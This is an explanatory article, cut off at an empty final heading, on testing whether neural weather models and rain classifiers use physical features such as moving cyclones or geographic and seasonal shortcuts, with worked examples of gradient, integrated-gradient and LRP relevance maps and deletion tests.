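# Checking whether neural weather models use physical features or geographic shortcuts

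## Neural weather models and what they are given to read

A neural weather model is a neural network that has learned from past weather to forecast either the whole atmosphere or one event, such as heavy rain in a region. The older method, numerical weather prediction, solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid. Most neural models contain no such equations. Developers train them on decades of past weather, adjusting their weights (the numbers that set how strongly each internal value affects the next) until the output is close to the weather that followed. As Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, a model trained this way can use any relationship in the data that helps the forecast, even one that nobody has described. A good forecast of rain on the Norwegian coast may therefore be based on the approaching storm,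 or on cruder information about where and when it tends to rain.

Weather services already depend on these models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a neural model, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS, since February 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables. A second version of the AIFS went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, runs its own neural global models. The National Hurricane Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its combined track and intensity guidance in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Britain's Met Office is more cautious. Its *Exploring future forecasting* describes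 a trial of Google's WeatherNext 3, but national warnings are still based on physics-based models.

Much of the research on what happens inside such models concerns GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Aurora from Microsoft Research and FourCastNet from Nvidia, which belong to an earlier generation. Their developers made them open source, so anyone can download them and examine how they work. ECMWF ran all three live for comparison until May 2026, when Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) called them "increasingly out of date" in *Farewell to the external AI models*.

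### Reanalysis, fields and anomalies

Observations of past weather have many gaps. Stations cluster on land, balloons go up at set hours, and satellites cover the early decades poorly or not at all. Reanalysis fills these gaps by using a physical model of the atmosphere to spread information from the observations to the places and times between them, as ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) explains. The result is a complete gridded record. ERA5, the European reanalysis on which most current neural weather models train, has a value for every hour since 1940 at points about 31 km apart.

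ERA5 is still an estimate, and it somewhat understates violent weather. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, give the example of Storm Egon, which crossed the Channel in January 2017. Instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 metres per second, compared with 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in its successor, ERA6, which is due to appear in phases from late 2027. A network trained on ERA5 learns storms as ERA5 represents them, including gusts that are too weak.

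A live forecast starts from an analysis, which is the same sort of blend made for the present moment. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre's system combines new observations with the previous short-range forecast. It also reports a trial of a neural model that skips this step and forecasts directly from observations, but GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet need the finished analysis grid.

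Each physical quantity on that grid forms a field, like one colour channel of a digital photograph. Three kinds of field come up often. Sea-level pressure, in hectopascals (hPa), shows highs and lows at the ground. Wind is split into two fields, its eastward and northward components, often taken where the pressure is 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. Geopotential height is approximately the height at which the pressure has dropped to a chosen value. For 500 hPa that is about 5.5 km, and dips in the 500 hPa surface mark low-pressure systems aloft.

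Developers often convert the raw values into anomalies, or departures from normal. Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski, in *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*, who trained a small network to forecast heavy rain in Western Norway, used

a = (x − m) / s

where x is the value at a grid point, m is the mean at that point over the training years, and s is a single standard deviation for the whole map. Suppose the pressure is 975 hPa at a point where it averages 1,005, and s is 10 hPa. The network then receives −3. They chose one s for the whole map because dividing by the local spread would have shrunk the signal exactly where the weather varies most, as it does over the North Atlantic.

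Subtracting the mean removes the average map, so a place where pressure is always low no longer stands out. But each grid point keeps the same position in the array in every sample, and a network can still use that position if it helps.

### Forecasting the next state of the atmosphere

GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet are global forecasters. Given the state of the atmosphere now, they output the state six hours later. Richards, in *Foundational Deep Learning Models for Global Weather Forecasting*, sets out how they differ. Write X(t) for all the fields at time t. FourCastNet goes from X(t) directly to X(t+1), the state one step later. GraphCast takes the present state and the previous one, predicts the change, and adds it to the present:

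X(t+1) = X(t) + f(X(t), X(t−1))

Aurora takes the same two states but outputs X(t+1) itself. Each model's output then becomes input for the next step. Lead time is the time between the weather given to the model and the moment it forecasts, so a ten-day lead time takes forty passes through a model with six-hour steps. From the second or third pass onwards, the model works only from its own earlier output.

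GraphCast's full grid has 721 by 1,440 points, a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it handles five surface variables and six more at each of 37 pressure levels, or about 236 million numbers for one state. An encoder compresses these into internal vectors, a processor exchanges information between locations over many layers, and a decoder turns the result back into weather variables. The numbers in the internal vectors have no labels such as "pressure" or "wind". People call these models black boxes mostly because of this and because of their size. Aurora, for example, has about a billion weights.

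Global forecasting models are also given information about place and date directly. According to Richards, GraphCast's inputs include a land–sea mask, the height of the terrain and the time, and the points of its internal mesh carry their latitude and longitude. Aurora receives land, terrain and soil maps, an encoding of position, and the time in seconds since 1 January 1970. FourCastNet takes no such maps, but it learns an encoding for each patch of the grid. These inputs are physically relevant because mountains lift air, sunshine depends on latitude and season, and the effect of the Earth's rotation on the wind changes with latitude. A model that ignored location would forecast worse. Networks can therefore be expected to contain geographic information, and finding it there proves little about whether they also use the weather.

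### Answering one question with a convolutional network

A classifier performs a much smaller task. It takes the weather maps for one day and returns the probability of some event. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues built a network that returns seven probabilities of heavy rain in one region, one for the same day and one for each of the next six days. It computes all seven in a single pass, without feeding its output back in as input.

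The model is a convolutional neural network, a type first developed for images. The input is three fields (sea-level pressure and the two wind components) on a grid of 128 by 128 points, 117 km apart. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies each value in a window of three by three points by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights on the left of the window are negative and those on the right are positive, the sum is large wherever the field rises from left to right. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance which patterns a filter will detect. The weights stay the same as the filter moves, so away from the edges, a pattern produces the same response wherever it lies on the grid.

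The network next sets negative responses to zero and then pools the map, keeping only the largest value from each two-by-two block of points. Pooling halves the map's width and height and discards the exact position of the response within the block. Filtering and pooling then repeat. The four rounds use 16, 32, 64 and 128 filters, while the map shrinks from 128 points a side to 64, 32, 16 and 8. Early filters respond to edges and gradients, and later ones combine those responses into larger shapes. After the fourth round, each cell represents a square nearly 1,900 km across and draws on a still wider area around it.

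This leaves 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 numbers. The final layers arrange them in one long row, connect each to 128 units, and connect those units to the seven outputs. Unlike the filters, these layers can treat the same feature differently depending on its location, because each of the 8,192 numbers has its own weights. They can give a deep low west of Norway heavy weight and ignore the same low over Siberia. The network needs some way to distinguish locations, since a storm over Siberia will not bring rain to Bergen. But the same weights would also allow it to respond to one patch of the map regardless of what kind of weather system is passing through.

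A classifier has only a few outputs, so a researcher can explain it by asking which inputs raised a particular probability. To explain a global forecaster, the researcher must first choose one of its millions of outputs, such as the wind at one place three days ahead, and then trace it back through every pass of the model.

### Cyclones and the storm track

A mid-latitude cyclone is a low-pressure system, typically around 1,000 km across, that forms outside the tropics and brings much of the wind and rain to places like north-western Europe. It differs from a hurricane, which draws its energy from warm tropical seas. Many of the cyclones that reach Norway begin off the coast of North America or near the southern tip of Greenland. They take several days to travel east along the North Atlantic storm track, the corridor they usually follow. At the Norwegian coast, their moist air rises over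 the mountains and cools, and the water falls as rain.

The track explains why heavy rain is somewhat predictable days ahead and why the task changes with lead time. One day before the rain, the cyclone is usually on the map, but five or six days before, it often has not formed, and a network is given only the conditions from which the cyclone might develop.

Pressure is lowest at the centre of a cyclone, but the wind is strongest some way out, because wind speed depends mainly on how steeply pressure changes from one place to the next. Near the centre, pressure is nearly uniform, so the wind is light. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues report that the strongest winds are often about 500 km from the centre, or four to five points on their grid, ahead of the storm and to the right of its path. They link these winds to a fast-moving cold front, the leading edge of a mass of colder air. A network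 that responds to pressure in one spot and to wind in another may therefore be responding to a single storm.

Forecast models can also get a storm's pressure right and its winds wrong. In a benchmark on Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in November 2023, four neural models reproduced the storm's minimum pressure well but, according to Richards, all underestimated its strongest winds.

### What a forecast score leaves out

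A forecast score compares a network's output with what happened, regardless of how the network produced it. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues start from this point, noting that training only minimises a mathematical loss and that a network can reach a low loss through correlations that have no causal connection with the event. Suppose two networks forecast rain for the same coast, one by responding to cyclones wherever they move and the other by responding to low pressure in a fixed area offshore and to signs of autumn in the maps. The two could earn nearly the same score as long as cyclones, low pressure in that area and autumn coincide in the test years as they did in the training years.

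The difference could matter most for rare events. Heavy rain that falls on one day in twenty gives a model plenty of examples to learn from, but a record has no precedent at that place, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Researchers disagree about how well neural models forecast records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared the neural models GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the cases in which a record was broken, while the neural models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms.

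Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, think that comparing single forecasts is unfair. A network trained on squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes, which flattens extremes. A single run of a physical model is one possible outcome, so it can be as extreme as real weather. They therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts from the same start. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records over land were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The result is strong, but it covers only one year and does not include rain. Averaging also matters when explaining a network's errors, because a network that forecasts too weak a storm may have detected the storm and then averaged it away.

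Testing a network in a different climate can also help show why it is skilful, because the change can break correlations it relies on. Richards reports that researchers ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the AIFS on weather from 1955 and 2023 and on a simulated 2049. Overall skill stayed high, but all three models drifted too cold over land when they started from unusually warm conditions, which suggests a bias towards the climate of their training data.

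Even a change in the starting analysis can make a neural model less accurate. Before ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran the neural models from the new system's analysis. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and the existing version of the AIFS lost accuracy. GraphCast's average bias over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but its forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia. The researchers suggest that the new treatment of sea ice might be responsible, but this is a guess about what GraphCast relies on, and the scores cannot confirm it.

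## What counts as a geographic shortcut

A network uses a geographic shortcut when it relies on place or season instead of the weather that causes an event. For example, it could forecast heavy rain in Western Norway by giving a higher probability in November than in May, regardless of which storms were present. Its probabilities could be right on average, because November is wetter there than May. But it would give much the same probability for every day in November, so forecasters couldn't use it to decide which days need a flood warning.

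A model that relies on a fixed region responds to the day's weather, but only in that region. It might predict a higher probability of rain whenever pressure is low over a certain patch of the Norwegian Sea, whether the low pressure belongs to a cyclone heading for the coast, a cyclone about to turn north or a broad trough that has been there for a week.

A storm-following reading moves with the storm and changes with the storm's physical effect. The probability rises when a cyclone is heading for Norway, wherever the cyclone is, and falls if the cyclone weakens or turns away.

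If p is the probability of heavy rain, the difference lies in what p depends on:

geographic shortcut: p = g(season)

fixed-region reading: p = g(weather inside a fixed box)

storm-following reading: p = g(position, strength and path of the storm)

Real networks can mix physical features and geographic shortcuts, so the practical question is usually how much each contributes. Even when the date is not an input, a network can infer the time of year from the weather maps, because pressure and wind patterns differ between seasons. In a global forecaster, the equivalent shortcut would be to output the usual weather for each location and date.

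### One storm in three places

Suppose the weather map is at its November average everywhere except for one deep cyclone, which moves along the storm track at 750 km a day. We consider three starting positions for the cyclone: just off the Norwegian coast, 1,500 km upstream of there (about as far from Bergen as Reykjavik is), and off Japan. For each one, we want the probability of heavy rain in Western Norway today and in two days.

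| Kind of model | Storm off Norway | Storm 1,500 km upstream | Storm off Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic shortcut | November rate on both days | November rate on both days | November rate on both days |
| Fixed-region reading, with a box off Norway | High today, near normal in two days | Near normal on both days | Near normal on both days |
| Storm-following reading | High today, near normal in two days | Near normal today, high in two days | Near normal on both days |

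Moving the storm doesn't change the probability given by a model that relies on season alone. If the model infers the season from the maps, a deep low might make the day look more wintry and raise the probability slightly, but by about the same amount in all three places.

In the table, the fixed-region and storm-following models differ only when the storm is upstream and the forecast is for two days ahead. A same-day forecast can't be used to distinguish them, because a storm that brings rain to Norway today has to be near Norway today.

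Even the two-day forecast can be misleading, because the Bergen network of Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski has separate output weights for each lead time. Training could in principle make each output rely on its own box, such as the sea off Norway for today and the sea around Iceland for two days ahead. These boxes would produce the same results as a storm-following model in every cell of the table.

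To expose this shortcut, a researcher would have to vary the storm's direction as well as its position. For example, they could keep the cyclone near Iceland but alter the surrounding winds to steer it towards Greenland. Rain in Norway would then be unlikely, so a storm-following model would give it a lower probability, while a model that responds to any low pressure in the Iceland box would still give it a high one. The definition of a storm-following reading therefore includes the storm's physical effect as well as its position.

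Reading a fixed region is a cruder rule but not necessarily a bad one, because low pressure off the coast drives wind onto the mountains and many lows near Iceland go on to Norway. The rule fails when a cyclone takes an unusual path or the storm track shifts.

### When a model should depend on place

A model that gave Norway a high probability of rain because it correctly detected a cyclone off Japan would still be forecasting badly, since most storms there don't affect Norwegian weather over the next few days. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues found that cyclones over Asia and the Pacific contributed negligibly to their network's predictions. They had expected this because these regions are mostly disconnected from heavy rain in Western Norway, except in rare cases when a tropical storm turns into a mid-latitude one.

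A good forecast needs some facts about places. The same wind brings more rain to the Norwegian mountains than it would to flat land, coastlines mark where the air's supply of moisture changes, and the storm track helps determine where a cyclone will go next. A model should use these facts to adjust the effect of the weather, not as a substitute for it. For example, its forecast for the Norwegian mountains should still change when the wind changes.

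Some weather follows so regularly from place and time that a model can forecast it without information from other locations. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes an experiment on GraphCast and Aurora that removed the processor, the part of the model that passes information between locations. The output still showed a 12-hour tidal pattern. Such tides are real. The sun heats the atmosphere, which makes pressure rise and fall twice a day in step with local solar time. A model could calculate these tides from longitude and the time, and that calculation would be physically sound even though it depends on location.

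Both models receive two states six hours apart. Because a 12-hour wave reverses every six hours, a model could also get the tide by reversing the change between those states. The tidal pattern alone does not show which method the models use.

The same model may also depend on place in one situation and on a storm in another. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which assigns each input value a share in the output, to Aurora's treatment of the Great Storm of 1987. The shares for temperature, wind and sea-level pressure were concentrated at the head of the cyclone and along its fronts. In the comparison baseline, they were instead "geographically locked" to static features such as the terrain of Scandinavia. Mountains affect the weather on quiet days too, so calling this a shortcut would require showing that Aurora responds to the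 mountains instead of the weather around them.

Training can also produce regional biases that have a physical basis. Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, studied networks trained on hourly weather over mainland France. They mapped which inputs affected a local forecast and summarised the most influential areas as ellipses, which show direction as well as position. Their preliminary results include systematic biases that correlate with known physical occurrences. Such a bias could improve forecasts in ordinary weather and worsen them in unusual conditions, so labelling it simply "physical" or "spurious" would be incomplete.

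### How location gets into a network

Location information enters the Bergen network mainly through its final layers, which have separate weights for each position. After the last round of filtering, 64 cells remain, each with its own 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights.

A fully connected network has no filters, so each point on the input map has its own weights from the first layer onwards. If a storm moves by one grid point, the network processes it with different weights, and nothing in the design makes the response stay the same. The network has to learn the response separately at each position, from the storms that passed there in the training years.

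Global models receive location directly as input, and GraphCast also computes on a fixed mesh. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) explains that GraphCast uses a mesh because it covers the globe almost evenly, while a latitude–longitude grid is badly distorted near the poles, where its lines converge. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) explains that the mesh has 40,962 nodes and that 16 processor layers successively update a list of 512 numbers at each node.

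GraphCast uses the same weights at every node, much as a convolutional filter does at every position, but its nodes differ in ways that could reveal their location. The mesh combines coarse and fine versions, so some nodes have long-distance connections that their neighbours lack. Each node also has a fixed latitude and longitude. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) examined internal features that stay at the same nodes even when the weather moves to other longitudes, and suggest that GraphCast may exploit coordinates or shortcuts that make sense only within its own architecture.

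Season is easier to overlook because it can still affect the data after the usual pattern seems to have been removed. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues subtracted one mean per grid point, calculated over the whole training period, so January maps still differ systematically from July maps. They also used the same threshold for heavy rain all year, a daily average above 23.2 mm over the region, so events can be more common in some months than in others. A network could therefore gain some skill by recognizing the season.

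A rough calculation shows how much a model can gain from the season alone. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy rain falls on 8% of days in the wetter half of the year and 2% in the drier half, which gives the 5% average of the Bergen data. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues score their network by the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the days with heavy rain above the others. A model that always predicts a 5% chance of heavy rain would score 0.05, while one that uses only which half of the year it is would score about 0.08.

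The network scored 0.60 for same-day rain, far more than season could explain, and 0.11 for rain six days ahead. The baselines were a constant probability and a forecast that repeats the current day's outcome, and neither includes the season. With the invented rates, season alone would supply nearly half of the six-day gain over the constant forecast. The real share could be smaller or larger, but the comparison does not rule out a seasonal shortcut at lead times when the cyclone responsible for the rain often does not exist yet.

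Researchers can remove much of this seasonal signal beforehand, for example by subtracting a separate mean for each calendar day. The input then shows how unusual a map is for the time of year. But this can also remove useful information, because season physically affects rain, for instance by changing how much moisture the air can hold.

### Why early checks could not separate the readings

The first checks of this kind in the geosciences tested whether a network relied on a physically sensible region. In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, noted at the time was a first for the field. They began with a pattern that climate scientists already understood well, so they could check whether the method recovered it.

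Researchers trained a small fully connected network to tell El Niño, a warming of the surface of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, from its cold counterpart, La Niña. The inputs were monthly global maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, from 1880 to 1990 for training and from 1990 to 2017 for testing. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. The relevance maps, which show how much each input point contributed to the output, highlighted mainly the tropical Pacific.

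This was a sensible test of LRP, but it could not show whether the network was reading a fixed region or responding to the El Niño pattern itself. The label came from the average temperature anomaly in a fixed box, between 5°S and 5°N and between 170°W and 120°W. Reading that fixed region was therefore the right way to do this task, and a network that averaged the temperatures in the box and checked the sign would have been almost perfect.

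The comparison with linear regression, which got only 81.5% of months right, does not change this. An average over a box is a linear calculation, so some linear rule should do very well. The regression probably scored low because the method Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff chose related each point on the map to the index separately and then added up the results. They instead took the network's higher score as evidence that its nonlinear calculations mattered.

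The study's strongest evidence comes from individual events. Some El Niños are warmest in the central Pacific and others further east, and the relevance shifted with them between two points on the equator about 5,600 km apart. The eastern point lies outside the box that defines the label, so the network was doing more than reproducing the box average. It had also learned to ignore similar anomalies in the western Pacific that were unrelated to El Niño.

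How far this shift counts as following the warm water depends on how the network works. Its first hidden layer has only eight units, each of which computes one weighted sum over the whole map. In the version of LRP that Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff describe for such inputs, a unit's weights alone determine how its relevance spreads over the map. These weights are fixed after training, so every relevance map is a blend of the same eight patterns. A shift from the central to the eastern Pacific means that different units dominated. This is more flexible than relying on a single box, but closer to relying on a few fixed regions than to following an object anywhere on the map. A few patterns are enough for El Niño because its warm water appears in only a few places.

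In their second example, the researchers did not build the label from the input. Another network used sea-surface temperatures to predict whether a spot near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal about 60 days later. It was right 67% of the time, and relevance was concentrated in the tropical and North Pacific, which earlier research had linked to temperatures on that coast. When the researchers shortened the lead time, the North Pacific became more important. This makes the example a better test of whether a network can find physically relevant areas, although those areas are still fixed regions of ocean.

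In a follow-up study, *Testing the reliability of interpretable neural networks in geoscience*, Toms, Kashinath and colleagues (2021) used a pattern that moves, the Madden–Julian oscillation. This large region of cloud and rain forms over the western Indian Ocean and travels east to the Pacific in 30 to 60 days. The researchers trained fully connected networks to identify which of eight phases the oscillation was in from tropical maps of wind, temperature, moisture, geopotential and outgoing heat radiation, which indicates cloud. They removed the seasonal cycle and trained a separate network for each week of the year, so the networks had little opportunity to use the season as a shortcut.

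The network for mid-January identified the correct phase in 74% of cases and was within one phase in 92%. Guessing among eight phases would be right about 12% of the time. Across the year, the networks were nearly twice as accurate as linear regression. In four examples of phase 7, relevance was assigned to clouds around the Maritime Continent (the islands and seas around Indonesia), where, according to earlier research, the cloud and rain of that phase occur.

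Each phase is defined largely by position. Dividing the journey into eight phases reduces a moving system to eight nearly static patterns, so a network can identify the phase by checking which parts of the map are cloudy. The relevance would then move east from one phase to the next even if the network had learned only a set of fixed regions. Toms, Kashinath and colleagues also report that fully connected networks were more accurate on this task than convolutional ones. This is consistent with the task depending on position, because fully connected networks have separate weights for every position.

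In a 2021 paper, Frances Davenport and Noah Diffenbaugh applied the method to heavy rain in the US Midwest, a problem closer to the Norwegian one. Their university, Stanford (2021), called the work one of the first uses of AI to analyse the causes of long-term changes in extreme events. Their convolutional network received maps of sea-level pressure and 500 hPa geopotential height over the United States and the surrounding oceans, and had to identify the 5% of days with the most rain in the Midwest. They standardised the values at each grid point by calendar day, which largely removed the ordinary seasonal cycle.

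The network flagged 91% of the extreme days, but only 28% of the days it flagged had extreme rain, compared with 0.5% of the days it did not flag. On average, relevance for the flagged days was highest over the Midwest. Davenport and Diffenbaugh found this encouraging because the network had no information about where the rain had fallen, only whether a day counted as extreme.

The map is encouraging, since a network that relied on season or on an unrelated region would probably not have produced it. But the forecast was for the same day, when the weather system responsible has to be over or near the Midwest, so a network that followed low-pressure systems would produce much the same average map as one that responded to any low pressure in a fixed Midwestern box.

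On the validation day with the highest predicted probability of extreme rain, relevance fell on a trough over the Midwest and a surface low slightly to the east. On the day with the lowest probability, the network treated low geopotential height over the East Coast as evidence against rain in the Midwest. The network therefore did more than detect low pressure anywhere on the map, but a model that applied opposite weights to pressure in two fixed regions could do the same.

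Davenport and Diffenbaugh used the network to study why extreme rain had increased. They found that the weather patterns behind it had not become significantly more frequent from 1981 to 2019, but that those patterns had come to produce heavier rain. This conclusion depends on the network identifying the same kind of weather in the 2010s as in the 1980s. If the network responded to something that only accompanied those patterns, and that association changed, its count of the patterns would change even if their actual frequency did not.

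Guillaume-Castel and colleagues cite the El Niño study and the Midwest study as evidence that networks can, on average, use plausible regions. But they object that neither study shows whether an individual prediction uses the right weather system. They chose Norwegian rain partly because cyclones move. Two or three days before the rain, the storm is often more than a thousand kilometres from the coast it will hit, and successive storms approach along different paths.

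## How relevance maps are computed and where they mislead

To find out whether a network used the right weather system on a given day, researchers have to explain that day's prediction. LRP is one of several attribution methods, which calculate the shares shown in a relevance map. Researchers can trace the calculation because every weight in the network is available. But they can sensibly define a share in several ways, which can produce different maps for the same prediction.

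A network with two inputs is enough to show the differences. Its only hidden unit multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1, adds the results and sets a negative sum to zero. The output is three times what is left:

f = 3 × max(0, x₁ − x₂)

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 3. In this example, x₁ is the strength of a low west of Norway, x₂ is the strength of a high over Scandinavia that keeps the low away from the coast, and f is a score for heavy rain.

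### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, because a small rise in x₁ raises the output by three times as much and a small rise in x₂ lowers it by three times as much. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient at every grid point, so the method is practical on large grids.

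A gradient measures sensitivity. The gradient for the low is 3 whether the low's strength is 2, as here, or 20, so it doesn't show how much the low contributed to the output. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of 6 for the low and −3 for the high, which add up to the output.

Essafouri and colleagues computed gradients of surface rain with respect to the eastward wind at several heights in their forecast model for France. They used SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. For rain in Paris, the wind at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, had an area of influence nearly four times as large as that of the wind 10 metres above the ground. This fits the real atmosphere, where upper-level features act over greater distances. But in the maps, gradients jumped between neighbouring grid points and spread over a wider area as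 the model took more steps. SmoothGrad blurred the noise without recovering any physical structure.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also goes wrong when a unit has a threshold. Suppose the low has to exceed the high by 0.5 before the score rises, so that f = 3 × max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). The output is now 1.5, but the gradients are still 3 and −3, so the shares add up to 3 rather than 1.5.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path. The researcher chooses a baseline b, usually an input without any signal, and moves in a straight line from b to the real input x:

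IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

With a baseline of zero, the unit passes its threshold halfway along the line. The gradients are zero on the first half and 3 and −3 on the second, so they average 1.5 and −1.5. The shares are 3 and −1.5, which add up to the true output of 1.5.

The answer depends on the baseline, though. If the baseline for the original network, without a threshold, contains the same high but no low, integrated gradients gives 3 to the low and 0 to the high, because the high is the same in the baseline and the real input. Both this answer and the earlier one are correct, because the earlier one compares the day with a blank map and this one compares it with a day that had the high but not the low.

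In maps of anomalies, zero means average weather. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) points out that a value near the average therefore gets a share near zero, even if the network is very sensitive to it. If the average is a year-round mean, as it is for the Bergen network, any method that measures shares from zero will also mix the effects of storms and season.

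### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. In the example, the relevance of 3 goes entirely to the hidden unit, since nothing else feeds the output. The hidden unit then divides it between the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. Write zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ for the contribution of value aⱼ to unit k, and Rₖ for the relevance of that unit. The plain rule is

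Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ

The low contributed 2 and the high −1, for a sum of 1, so the low receives 2/1 × 3 = 6 and the high receives −1/1 × 3 = −3. In a deep network, this step repeats layer by layer down to the input grid. If the units have no thresholds, the total in every layer equals the output score.

Multiplying the input by the gradient gave the same shares. According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), the two methods always agree in a network of linear layers, max pooling and rectified units (which set negative sums to zero). Plain LRP therefore inherits the gradient's noise, and most other versions of LRP are attempts to get cleaner maps.

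The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ + ε sₖ)) Rₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the unit's sum is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. With ε = 0.25 at the hidden unit, the low gets 2/1.25 × 3 = 4.8 and the high −1/1.25 × 3 = −2.4. The shares now total 2.4, so 0.6 of the output has vanished. The loss is greatest where evidence nearly cancels. If the high had a strength of 1.9, the output would be 0.3 and plain LRP would give shares of 6 and −5.7, which is a lot of relevance for such a small score. The epsilon rule reduces them to about 1.7 and −1.6.

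The α1β0 rule counts only positive contributions, which the superscript + marks:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺) Rₖ

The low made the only positive contribution, so it receives all 3 and the high receives 0. The name comes from a more general rule that scales positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. A contribution is the product of an input and its weight, so an unusually low pressure, which is a negative anomaly, contributes positively if its weight is also negative.

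| Method | Share of the low | Share of the high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Plain LRP | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, ε = 0.25 | 4.8 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| LRP, α1β0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The α1β0 map is the tidiest, but it leaves out the opposing evidence. A forecaster would see a low and no sign of the high that halved the score. The gamma rule, another variant, gives positive weights extra influence and can gradually remove the opposing evidence as γ increases. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists as a known result that the gamma rule approaches the rule with β = 0. In the example, γ = 1 gives 4 for the low and −1 for the high, and γ = 10 gives about 3.1 and −0.1.

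None of these methods calculates what would happen if an input were absent. Removing the low would make the unit's sum −1 and reduce the output from 3 to 0. This drop of 3 is half the share that plain LRP gives the low. Removing the high would raise the output from 3 to 6, which matches plain LRP's share of −3. The α1β0 rule therefore matches the effect of removal only for the low, and plain LRP only for the high.

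### Testing a map by deletion

Researchers usually have no correct relevance map to compare with, so they test whether a map is faithful, meaning that it highlights the inputs that affect the network's output. The most common test is to delete the highlighted inputs and see how the output changes. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a Korean network that forecasts rain one to six hours ahead. The network's inputs are seven radar maps taken ten minutes apart, plus longitude, latitude, year, month and day.

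For each attribution method, they ranked the input points by their share of the relevance, removed the top few per cent, ran the network again and measured how much skill it lost. They repeated this with larger and larger deletions. If a method has found the points that matter, skill should drop steeply at first and more slowly later. Integrated gradients produced the steepest drop, so they chose it for their maps.

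The network is now mainly of historical interest. Its skill was comparable with that of MetNet, a Google network from 2020, and the consultations behind the study ran from 2022 to 2023. The deletion test is still standard, and researchers have since used versions of it on newer forecast models.

However, the deletion test checks the order of the positive shares and little else. In the two-input example, plain LRP, the epsilon rule and α1β0 all rank the low first, and deleting the low brings the output to zero. The three maps therefore get the same score, even though one of them leaves out the high.

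A related test, faithfulness correlation, deletes random groups of points and compares the sum of their shares with the change in the output. In the example, the α1β0 shares get a correlation of 1 over the three possible deletions, compared with 0.94 for plain LRP. Because correlation ignores constant offsets, the missing −3 doesn't lower the score when there are only two inputs. The order can reverse on larger networks, where Bommer and colleagues found that the α-β rule was less faithful than plain LRP.

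Deletion also creates weather that could never occur. Replacing part of a cyclone with average pressure leaves a hole with sharp edges, and a network may lose skill because of those edges rather than the missing part of the storm. Deletion can understate relevance when neighbouring points are correlated. If they carry nearly the same information, deleting one changes little, however much the network relies on that area.

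A map can also be faithful without being useful to a forecaster. Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration who tried Kim and colleagues' system found its attribution maps hard to understand. They thought they would be unlikely to use the maps at work, where they often have to decide quickly. The sample is very small, but the result shows that a good deletion score is weak evidence that a person can interpret the map.

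### When methods disagree

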